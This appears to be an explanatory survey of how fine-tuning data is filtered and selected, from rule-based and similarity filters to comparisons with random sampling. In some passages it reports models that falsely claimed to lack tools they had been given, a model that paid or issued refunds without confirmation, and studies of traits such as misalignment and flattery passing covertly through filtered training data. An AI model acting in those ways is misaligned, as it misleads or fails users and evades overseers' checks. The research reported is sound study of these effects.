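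A rule can detect more when software runs the output instead of only reading it. For *LLM4Cov* (2026), researchers had a model write tests for computer chip designs and ran the tests in a simulator. They kept an example only if it exercised at least half of the design and improved this coverage by at least 1%. Of the steps in building the dataset, this filter most increased the share of tests that the simulator could run.

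### When public data teaches a model to refuse

The largest reported effect of a rule-based filter comes from a comparison that kept the dataset size the same. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools such as a calendar and a mailbox. Their raw mix contained 5,976 examples from a simulated office and 15,001 from public datasets. Many of the public examples included stock refusals in which an assistant claimed to have no suitable tool.

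For the clean mix, the researchers removed 1,751 public examples with such refusals. They also capped the number of public examples that began without a tool call, and removed an arithmetic question that the assistant answered without a tool. They replaced the removed examples with other public ones, so the clean mix had 20,975 examples, close to the raw mix's 20,977. Both models trained for two epochs.

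The table shows results for the office tasks and for two parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. One part requires the model to call the right tool, and the other offers only unsuitable tools, so the model should not call any:

| Test | Untuned model | Raw mix | Clean mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office tasks | 52.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Calls the right tool | 88.0% | 31.4% | 84.8% |
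| Makes no call when no tool fits | 88.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The model trained on the raw mix made no tool call for 374 of 400 simple requests. In 255 of these cases, it responded that it had no access to the tool it had been given. The office tasks did not reveal the problem, because each one either clearly needed a tool or was clearly off-topic.

The 53-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, and dataset size cannot explain it. But the clean mix differed from the raw mix in three ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the recovery came from removing the refusals.

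The filter also removed useful examples. After training on the clean mix, the model correctly made no call in only 180 of the 240 cases where no tool fitted, down from 213 before tuning. For example, when a user asked about compound interest, it called a mortgage calculator. All the remaining public examples contained a tool call, so the model had almost no examples of rejecting a tool that seemed relevant but could not do the job. The drop was larger in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose score on this test fell from 81.2% to 35.4%.

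Kovalenko and Redchych then replaced 1,500 public examples with carefully chosen ones in which the assistant correctly turned down a tool of this kind. The larger model's score rose to 89.6%, slightly above the untuned model's, and it also became better at calling the right tool. But in an online shop that was not in its training data, it paid, cancelled or requested refunds without confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks, up from 24 with the clean mix and 7 before fine-tuning.

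### Traits that pass through a strict filter

In all these cases, a careful reader could have found the fault in the data. But a model can also pick up a trait from examples in which a reader would find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A rule-based filter removes every response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers then train a student model, which never sees the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. Afterward they ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

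In one case, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. Since the training data consisted only of numbers, no list of banned words could have prevented this.

Nief and colleagues trained with LoRA and found that the effect depended heavily on how many parameters LoRA added. It also depended on the system prompt, the general instructions placed before a conversation. When they tested the same wolf model without its training system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

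### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to imitate the numbers learns a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the data, almost none of the preference reached the student. They found the same mechanism in code and paraphrased text.

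A direction that represents cats in one model may represent something else in another. This would explain why early experiments found the effect only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared base model is not strictly necessary, though the effect is usually far weaker without one. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased teachers:

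| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student gives the teacher's favourite animal as the next word. These models were small, most with 160 million parameters, and longer training on numbers also made them worse at ordinary language. But the effect appeared when the researchers trained all the parameters of one model, so it can't be purely a side effect of LoRA.

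Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested which feature of the numbers transmitted the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40–92% of the effect in three small models and 5–36% in four larger ones with about a billion parameters. Much of the signal can therefore lie in frequencies across thousands of lists, which a filter that checks one example at a time cannot detect.

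In the larger models, the order and context of the numbers seem to matter more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the effect to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect. But to find them, a developer must already suspect a particular trait and have another version of the teacher for comparison.

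The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model, have it write training data, and train a fresh copy of the same base model on that data. Using a different base model for the student reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected examples from an existing preference dataset that slightly favoured flattery or misaligned behaviour. Training on these examples strengthened the traits in several different student models, while training on a random selection did not. The study used preference training rather than SFT, and the selected examples were ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

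The same paper presents a way to look for hidden traits without knowing them in advance. The method searches for a system prompt that makes the model more likely to produce the training data. For the selected data, it found prompts describing the hidden trait, while for random data it almost always returned generic ones.

Testing the student for the teacher's known traits is less reliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher with one favourite colour can produce a student that prefers another.

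## How do similarity filters work, and what do they get wrong?

Some similarity filters count shared words, so they miss paraphrases and delete different tasks with similar wording. Others compare embeddings, which can capture meaning, but the result depends on the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings), the text it reads and the similarity threshold. In the most careful tests, similarity filters helped a little when researchers had first ranked the examples by a score, because the top-ranked examples often include many near-copies. There is less evidence that the filters help on their own.

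### Shared words in the same order

ROUGE-L, the measure in Self-Instruct, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts. This is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

"Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" have seven words each, and the first six match. Their score is $12/14$, or 0.86, which is above Self-Instruct's threshold of 0.7, so its filter would drop whichever came second. "Explain why the sky is blue" and "What makes the daytime sky look blue" share only "the", "sky" and "blue" in order, so they score $6/13$, or 0.46. The filter would keep both, although the same answer would work for each.

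The filter can discard long instructions that ask for quite different things. Instructions in the Self-Instruct data average about 16 words, and two of that length can differ in four places and still score 0.75, which is high enough for one to be removed. The filter can also keep similar requests when one is much longer, because the extra length lowers the score. "Describe the water cycle" scores only 0.67 against "Describe the water cycle in three short sentences", so both stay.

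### Overlap of word sets and MinHash

Jaccard overlap ignores most of the order. It breaks each text into pieces, such as single words or runs of neighbouring words, and divides the number of different pieces that the texts share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The size of the pieces matters a great deal, as these pairs show:

| Pair of instructions | ROUGE-L | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, word pairs |
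|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the sea / the moon | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Explain why the sky is blue / What makes the daytime sky look blue | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Translate this sentence from French into English / from English into French | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| List foods that are safe / unsafe for dogs | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The only two prompts that mean the same thing get the lowest score in every column. The prompts in the last pair require opposite answers, but ROUGE-L scores them as duplicates.

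Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. Self-Instruct's 52,445 instructions form about 1.4 billion pairs, and two million examples form about two trillion. MinHash, a way of estimating Jaccard overlap from short fingerprints, makes each comparison much faster. A hash function assigns every possible piece a number that is effectively random, and the software stores only the smallest number for each text. The smallest number in the two texts together is equally likely to belong to any of their pieces. The two stored numbers match exactly when that piece is in both texts, so

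$$P(\text{the smallest numbers match}) = J(A,B)$$

With 100 hash functions, the share of matches estimates the overlap. If the true overlap is 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

A further step, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), avoids most of the comparisons. One way is to split the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare two texts only if all five numbers match in at least one group. The chance of this is

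$$1 - \left(1 - J^5\right)^{20}$$

The chance that the filter picks out a pair of texts is over 99.9% for an overlap of 0.8, 47% for 0.5 and about 5% for 0.3. It therefore finds nearly all close copies and skips most unrelated pairs. *SEDD* (2025), which speeds up the method on graphics processors (GPUs), calls MinHash with LSH a standard approach to finding approximate duplicates. However, MinHash with LSH cannot find two texts that say the same thing in different words.

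### Cosine similarity of embeddings

Embeddings are meant to close this gap. The filter measures the angle between two of them, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A good encoder should give the two questions about the sky a high score. However, it may also give a high score to two arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers, because they share a topic and style.

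Scores from different encoders are not on the same scale. Many language models produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts score highly. Suppose an encoder gives two texts the embeddings $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average embedding in the dataset is $(10, 0)$, subtracting it from both gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the similarity falls to −1. Whether the texts are duplicates depends on whether the first coordinate reflects their content.

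### Greedy admission and the DEITA filter

Most similarity filters in fine-tuning use greedy admission. The software goes through the examples in some order and adds each example $x$ to the selected set $S$ only if

$$\max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(x, s) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ (tau) is the threshold. The filter never goes back on a decision, so the order can change how many examples survive. Take these three instructions, with ROUGE-L and a threshold of 0.7:

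- A: Write a short poem about the sea
- B: Write a short poem about the moon
- C: Write a funny story about the moon

A and B score 0.86, B and C score 0.71, and A and C score 0.57. If A comes first, the filter keeps A, drops B and keeps C. If B comes first, it keeps B and drops A and C.

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe DEITA, a method that scores every example for complexity and quality. To train the two scoring models, they had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 seed examples into harder or better versions and rank the versions. DEITA multiplies the two scores and sorts the examples by the result. A greedy filter then goes down the list, skipping any example that is too similar to a higher-scoring one it has already kept, until it has enough examples.

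According to the paper, DEITA admits an example when its cosine distance to the nearest example already selected is below 0.9. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so this rule would keep close copies and reject only the most unusual examples. The method makes sense only if 0.9 is a limit on cosine similarity, and implementations should treat it as one.

A threshold of 0.9 removes close neighbours but does not ensure that the selected set is broad. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) used several methods to select 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000, then measured the effective rank of the embeddings, which is the number of independent directions they cover. It was 150.1 for DEITA's selection and 156.1 for a random one. Ranking by score had narrowed DEITA's set slightly, and the similarity filter had not offset this.

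### Clustering before comparing

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, use embeddings to remove semantic duplicates from very large collections. Their method has five steps, according to documentation from Nvidia, which offers software for it:

1. An encoder produces an embedding for each text.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters around central points.
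3. The software computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. It marks pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
5. It keeps one text from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

Dividing the texts into 100 clusters of equal size cuts the number of comparisons to about 1% of what it would be without clusters. But the software never compares texts in different clusters, so two paraphrases separated by a cluster boundary both stay in the dataset.

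Abbas and colleagues found that they could remove half of a large set of captioned images with little loss of performance. Their method also did better than earlier ones on C4, the web text in which Lee and colleagues had found many near-duplicates. Neither test used fine-tuning data.

### Which text the filter reads

A filter can compare prompts, responses or both, and each choice leads to different mistakes. Many datasets also split the prompt into an instruction and an input. Suppose three examples share the instruction "Correct the grammar in this sentence" and have these inputs:

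- She go to school
- Them apples is ripe
- I has two cats

A filter that compares only the instructions gives every pair a ROUGE-L score of 1 and keeps one example, so the student model is never trained on the other two mistakes. If the filter also compares the inputs, each pair shares six of ten words and scores 0.6, and all three examples stay. Including the inputs doesn't solve the problem when the instruction is long. With a 16-word instruction and the same three four-word inputs, each pair scores 0.8, and the filter again deletes two of the three examples. The same can happen when every prompt begins with a long list of tools or rules.

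Self-Instruct avoids the problem by filtering instructions before it adds inputs and outputs, so one instruction can have several instances. The problem arises when another developer applies the same filter to a finished dataset with one row per instance. On the Self-Instruct data, a filter that keeps one row per instruction would delete 29,994 of the 82,439 instances, or 36%.

The line between instruction and input is also arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that "write an essay about school safety" could equally be "write an essay about the following topic" with "school safety" as the input. If the topic is part of the instruction, "write an essay about school uniforms" would score 0.83 against the school safety version, and the filter would drop one of them. Both could stay as instances of one instruction if the topic is the input.

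*Efficient Training of Language Models through Data Selection Based on Quality and Coverage* (Zhu, Wang and Suzuki, 2026; title translated from Japanese) makes a good argument for comparing responses instead. The loss is computed only on the response, so two examples with nearly the same response can produce nearly the same update even if their prompts differ. The paper adds that a long prompt can hide the similarity between responses when a filter compares whole conversations. But a response-only filter would treat every answer of "Yes" as a duplicate, whatever the question.

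They tested both choices on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They first ranked the training examples by how much ordinary fine-tuning had reduced the loss on each, relative to its starting level. Then they took the top 10%, with or without a greedy cosine filter at 0.90. They made embeddings either from the whole text at once or by averaging the embeddings of its separate turns. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks:

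| Selection of 10% of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 28.6 |
| Top-ranked, no similarity filter | 28.0 |
| Filter on whole conversation, one embedding | 28.4 |
| Filter on whole conversation, averaged turns | 28.0 |
| Filter on responses, one embedding | 27.7 |
| Filter on responses, averaged turns | 28.2 |

None of the four filters brought the top-ranked examples up to the level of the random ones. The differences between the filters are small, and neither choice of text was better with both kinds of embedding.

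Zhu and colleagues got their best filtered result, 29.5, by adding two rules to the similarity filter, one on length and one on the assistant's share of the tokens in each example. With the rules alone, the score was 28.4, so the similarity filter appears to have added about a point. The researchers had noticed that the top of the ranking contained many very short, formulaic responses. Choosing examples from the middle of the ranking solved that problem just as well as filtering did, scoring 29.6 with no filter or extra rules.

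### Thresholds and encoders

Lowering the similarity threshold removes more paraphrases but also more examples that merely share a subject. The threshold is hardest to choose where these two groups have similar scores. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web text, a fixed cosine threshold such as 0.95 removes too many useful documents with scores near the cutoff. The method instead uses a weighted vote to decide which documents to remove when their similarities are between 0.90 and 1.00. It removes texts with shared wording before looking for shared meaning, so that the second comparison, which takes more compute, runs on fewer documents.

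A threshold that works with one encoder may fail with another. Liu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.8 to 0.9 with two encoders: LLaMA-1 13B, the model they were about to fine-tune, and E5-Large-V2, a model trained to produce sentence embeddings. The fine-tuned model did well at every threshold when they used LLaMA embeddings, but with E5 embeddings its performance fell significantly as the threshold changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that embeddings from the model itself also reflect features of the data that matter for its training.

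Nvidia's documentation instead recommends sentence encoders such as E5 and warns against general language models. Both recommendations may be sound, since Nvidia's software is meant to find texts with the same meaning, while DEITA is meant to select a useful training set. The experiment by Liu and colleagues was also not a fair test of the encoders, because it used the same threshold for both. If one encoder scores most pairs above 0.8 and the other does not, the same threshold removes far more examples with the first. A fairer test would set each encoder's threshold so that both remove the same number of examples.

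Encoders also cut off long texts. With Nvidia's example settings, the encoder processes only the first 512 tokens, about 5% of a 10,000-token chain of thought. Two solutions that start the same way but then diverge would therefore get similar embeddings. The same settings limit such errors by treating texts as duplicates only if their cosine similarity is above 0.99.

### What the similarity step contributes

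In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) compared data selection with and without a similarity filter, keeping the number of examples fixed. They scored each example by how much it helped a model with related tasks when used as a demonstration in the prompt. With the filter, they took examples from the highest score down, skipping any too similar to one already chosen, until they had 10% of the dataset. Without it, they took the top 10% by score.

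A judge compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. In the table, 1 means equally good, and 1.2 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the test prompts:

| Dataset and model | With similarity rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, Mistral-7B | 1.261 | 1.198 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.169 | 1.154 |
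| WizardLM, Mistral-7B | 1.308 | 1.239 |

The similarity rule helped in all four cases, by 1.5 to 6.9 percentage points, but most of the advantage over the full dataset remained without it. When scoring an example, Han and Huang test it on related tasks from several clusters. Removing this clustering lowered every result more than removing the similarity rule did.

This is good evidence that a similarity filter can improve a selection by score, but not that it would help a dataset nobody had ranked. Similar examples get similar scores, so ranking groups them together and creates redundancy that the original dataset may not have had. The main experiments also lacked a random baseline. Han and Huang used one only in a medical test of their complete method, where random selection usually did much worse than their method.

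Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, tested a similarity filter without any ranking. They had GPT-4o mini write 10,000 examples and revise each response, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different subsets. One filter started with a random example and greedily added others whose instructions had low ROUGE-L similarity to those already chosen. The other used a model judge, which kept an example only if the revised response was better than the first draft. They also drew random subsets. The score is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length:

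| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 10,000 | 43.96% |
| Model judge | 4,000 | 42.64% |
| ROUGE-L filter | 8,000 | 42.43% |

Neither filter improved on the full dataset, though the differences are smaller than the full-data score's standard error of 1.74 points. The judge did about as well as the ROUGE-L filter while keeping half as many examples. Mehri and colleagues report that both filters beat random subsets, but they show the random scores only in a graph. The result supports using filters to save training time, but not to make a better model. The ROUGE-L filter's saving was modest because it removed only a fifth of the data.

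The researchers in this experiment kept 8,000 of 10,000 examples using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.145, which is puzzlingly low. At that threshold, two 20-word instructions can share no more than two words in the same order. Nearly all ordinary English instructions contain words such as "the", "a" and "of", so it is hard to see how that many could pass. The researchers may have calculated similarity in some other way, and their thresholds are not a guide for other datasets.

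Two recent methods combine similarity with quality, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes. One of them, *Cure-SFT* (2026), removes redundant examples, has teacher models sort the rest into good, useless and fixable, and then repairs the fixable ones. With 10% of the data, it beat training on the full dataset. That comparison tests all three steps together, and the repairs alone could account for much of the gain, since they replace flawed responses with better ones.

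Cui and colleagues choose examples that together cover many concepts. The concepts are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each embedding by a few active features out of thousands. Each repeat of a concept adds less value, but no threshold rules it out. If the value of covering a concept grew with the square root of the number of examples, the first example would add 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The actual formula also gives more weight to examples with high quality scores, and separate limits control how many short and long examples the method can choose.

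They ran an ablation with Qwen3-1.7B and 50,000 examples per run:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 46.79 |
| Without links between broad and narrow concepts | 45.92 |
| Without length limits | 45.70 |
| Without quality weights | 45.35 |
| Without length limits or quality weights | 45.07 |

Every version chose examples by how well they covered the concepts, so the ablation does not show what coverage contributed. It suggests that quality and length mattered in a method designed mainly for diversity, but the gaps are small. In the main experiment, the complete method scored 46.31 on the same model, about half a point lower than in the ablation.

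### Resemblance to a target task

Some methods use the same cosine formula to keep the examples that most resemble a target task, such as a set of test questions, regardless of whether those examples resemble one another. If a dataset contained ten paraphrases of one school-level word problem, a similarity filter would keep one of them, while a method that looked for examples close to a test of word problems might keep all ten.

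*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind of method. The paper's software goes through the test questions in turn, adds the most similar unchosen training example for each, and repeats until the set is large enough. Taking turns prevents a few questions from determining most of the selection, but the set can still contain duplicates.

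"Redundancy" in their title refers to the embeddings, not the examples. In a first experiment, they replaced every number in the training examples' embeddings with 1 or −1, according to its sign. The selection was almost identical, and accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, was 87.72%, compared with 87.64% using the original embeddings. Most of the detail in the embeddings therefore made no difference to the selection.

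They then tried two ways of producing more useful embeddings. The first takes the internal activity of 18 layers of the encoder, compresses each layer with random weights, and joins the results. The second is whitening. If $e$ is an embedding and $\bar{e}$ is the average of many embeddings, the new embedding is

$$\tilde{e} = (e - \bar{e})\,W$$

Subtracting the average removes the direction that all the texts share, as in the earlier example with two numbers. The matrix $W$ then drops the directions in which the embeddings vary least and rescales the others to have equal variance, so that no single direction dominates the similarity.

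Shu and colleagues selected from two million fine-tuning examples and trained a 16-billion-parameter model. Training on all the examples gave an average of 83.25 on four benchmarks. The smaller selections gave these results:

| Selection method | 70,000 examples (3.5%) | 100,000 examples (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| Unmodified embeddings | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Compressed layers | 83.26 | 83.31 |
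| Whitened embeddings | 83.96 | 83.86 |

With unmodified embeddings, choosing the examples closest to the test questions was no better than choosing at random. Whitening the embeddings added more than a point at both sizes. The gain over the full dataset at 70,000 examples came mostly from GSM8K (1.80 points) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (1.36 points), while the MMLU score fell by about half a point.

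The advantage of whitening is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers tried two sizes for the whitened embeddings and reported the better result. They averaged each score over five runs but did not report the spread between runs. The method also used the test questions to select data, while random selection did not. Using them is reasonable if a developer knows which task the model will face, but the results are then weak evidence of performance on other tasks. It also makes contamination more dangerous, because the method will tend to pick any reworded test question in the training pool early, so the developer needs to remove such questions first.

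The random selection also shows how little most of this dataset contributed. Leaving out 96.5% of the examples at random cost only 0.67 points.

### Computing cost

MinHash needs no neural network, whereas an embedding filter has to run an encoder over every example. Comparing the embeddings afterwards takes much less time. Cui and colleagues timed several methods on one modern GPU as they selected 50,000 examples from the pool of 939,000. MIG and InsTag are earlier methods in which a language model first writes descriptive tags for every example:

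| Method | Embedding | Tagging | Scoring | Final selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 3h 13m | none | 4h 02m | 29 seconds | 7h 22m |
| DEITA | 3h 47m | none | 7h 40m | 76 seconds | 11h 38m |
| InsTag | none | 28h 28m | none | 8 seconds | 28h 28m |
| MIG | none | 28h 28m | 7h 40m | 22 minutes | 36h 34m |

DEITA's greedy filter took just over a minute of a run that lasted nearly 12 hours. A developer who saves the embeddings and scores can therefore try many thresholds with almost no extra computing time, and read the pairs just above and below each threshold before choosing one.

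## Do selection methods beat choosing examples at random?

On large, mixed pools of data, most selection methods do no better than random choice, and several do worse. Methods that choose examples similar to a known target task often beat random choice, mainly when they select few examples or can search a very large pool. A method from April 2026 beat random choice in every main comparison, but small changes to its settings removed the advantage. Choosing the longest examples has helped some models and badly harmed another.

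### The claim that less is more

Two papers from 2023 made small datasets popular. In LIMA ("less is more for alignment"), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people preferred this model's answers to those of models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger. AlpaGasus automated the selection by having GPT-3.5 rate the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a dataset produced with a version of Self-Instruct's pipeline, and keeping the 9,000 or so with the highest ratings.

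Diddee and Ippolito (2024) point out in *Chasing Random* that papers on selection often report that a model trained on the chosen subset wins most comparisons with one trained on the full dataset. A random subset might have won too, so such a win does not show that the method selects good examples. At the same number of epochs, the model trained on the full dataset also receives more updates. LIMA's examples came from different sources than the larger datasets, so size, origin and quality all changed at once.

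Random subsets sometimes beat the full dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets of 52,000 to 100,000 examples and on 10,000 random examples from each. Each random subset scored higher than its full dataset, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), random subsets scored within a point of the full dataset on reasoning tests for three small models.

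### Six methods on two large pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selection methods on far larger pools than most developers of such methods had used. One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million mostly synthetic examples from 16 sources. The other was 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them for three epochs. They also drew five random samples of the same size from each pool.

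Four of the methods score examples one at a time:

- LESS favours examples whose gradients resemble those of a set of target examples.
- IFD divides the loss on a response given its prompt by the loss on the response alone. A high value means the prompt did little to help the model predict the response.
- SelectIT has the model rate each example and takes account of how certain it is.
- The cross-entropy method picks the examples that the model finds hardest to predict.

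The other two methods select examples based on the set as a whole. DiverseEvol adds examples that are far from those already selected, and ZIP searches for a set of texts that a compression program cannot shrink much.

The table shows the average of six scores for reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following:

| Training data | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
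|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Full dataset | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

A method no better than random choice would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random samples, so about four of the 24 results should do so by luck, and five did. Ten results were worse than all five random samples, compared with about four expected by luck. Only one selection matched the full dataset, so the claim that a small subset beats the whole did not hold here either.

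Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test for each method, and no p-value was below 0.30. This adds little evidence, because the test seems to pool benchmarks with scores from about 30% to over 80%, and it could hardly detect a gain of one or two points with that much spread.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to two of the methods. LESS is meant to select examples for a specific task, but the researchers gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. They also simplified DiverseEvol because the original version would have needed more than a terabyte of memory. Even the simplified version took five to seven days on eight GPUs, while drawing a random sample takes almost no time.

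### Rankings that change with the test

Diddee and Ippolito compared four methods on smaller datasets: AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and choosing the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples chosen from each of four source datasets. They tested more than 60 configurations, each on four benchmarks, and used three random samples as the baseline.

The best method depended on how many examples the researchers chose. On Dolly, a dataset written by people, IFD did best with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000. The researchers measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to open-ended prompts. Only DEITA consistently beat random choice on this benchmark, and its lead shrank between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. To save money, the researchers used 300 of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about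 six points. Some of the changes in ranking could therefore be noise.

The best method also depended on the benchmark. Random choice came last on MMLU but was competitive on an average of several similar tests. The MMLU ranking means little because, with 1,000 examples, the scores that Diddee and Ippolito list for three of the methods all lie between 34.3% and 35.4%, whatever the dataset and training settings. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval were barely correlated, although both are supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions.

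One result favours selection. The researchers drew extra random samples that excluded every example any method had chosen, and models trained on these samples usually did worse than the other models. The methods therefore seem to find some useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to do about as well.

Selection can also cost more than it saves. These are the estimated costs of scoring each dataset, compared with training on all of it:

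| Dataset | Examples | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | 88,000 | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol | 196,000 | $50.00 | $130.00 | $427.00 | $216.00 |

If training costs grow in proportion to the data, training on 10,000 Alpaca examples costs about $3, which saves $12.60 per run. The savings would then cover the cost of DEITA on the third run. A developer who plans many runs on the same subset could save money with DEITA, but would save more by choosing examples at random.

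### Why high scores can mislead

A score that works on a small pool may fail on a large one because choosing the same number of examples from a larger pool selects more extreme ones. The 10,000 highest-scoring examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million. At that extreme, a high score may mostly reflect something odd about the text. For instance, the examples that IFD chose from OpenHermes had instructions averaging only 42 tokens.

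Ivison and colleagues tested this directly. They chose 10,000 examples at a time for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from the full 5.8 million, and trained Llama 2 7B on them. These are the average scores over the seven tasks:

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
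| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The perplexity and IFD selections got clearly worse with the larger pool, even though it contained everything in the smaller one. RDS+, which compares examples with samples of the target task, improved because a larger pool contains closer matches.

Ranking by a score can also leave out whole areas of the data. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured this loss of coverage. They grouped a dataset's embeddings into clusters and compared $P$, the shares of the full dataset in each cluster, with $Q$, the shares of the chosen subset:

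$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a subset and the full dataset is zero when both have the same mix. Random samples had the lowest values throughout, while five methods that favour difficult examples had higher ones. Across three sets of multiple-choice questions and two models, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90.

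These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage because they combine subsets of different sizes. A larger subset both resembles the full dataset more closely and gives the model more to learn from. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established causation.

A better test is to improve coverage and see whether scores rise. Pandia and colleagues divided the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, then took one at random from each. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as an ordinary random sample. They then chose between 1% and 25% of 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 dataset. Their method beat random choice in 11 of 15 comparisons, but the average gain was under one point on each of three benchmarks. With 5% of the data, it scored 4.7 points lower than random choice on a programming test.

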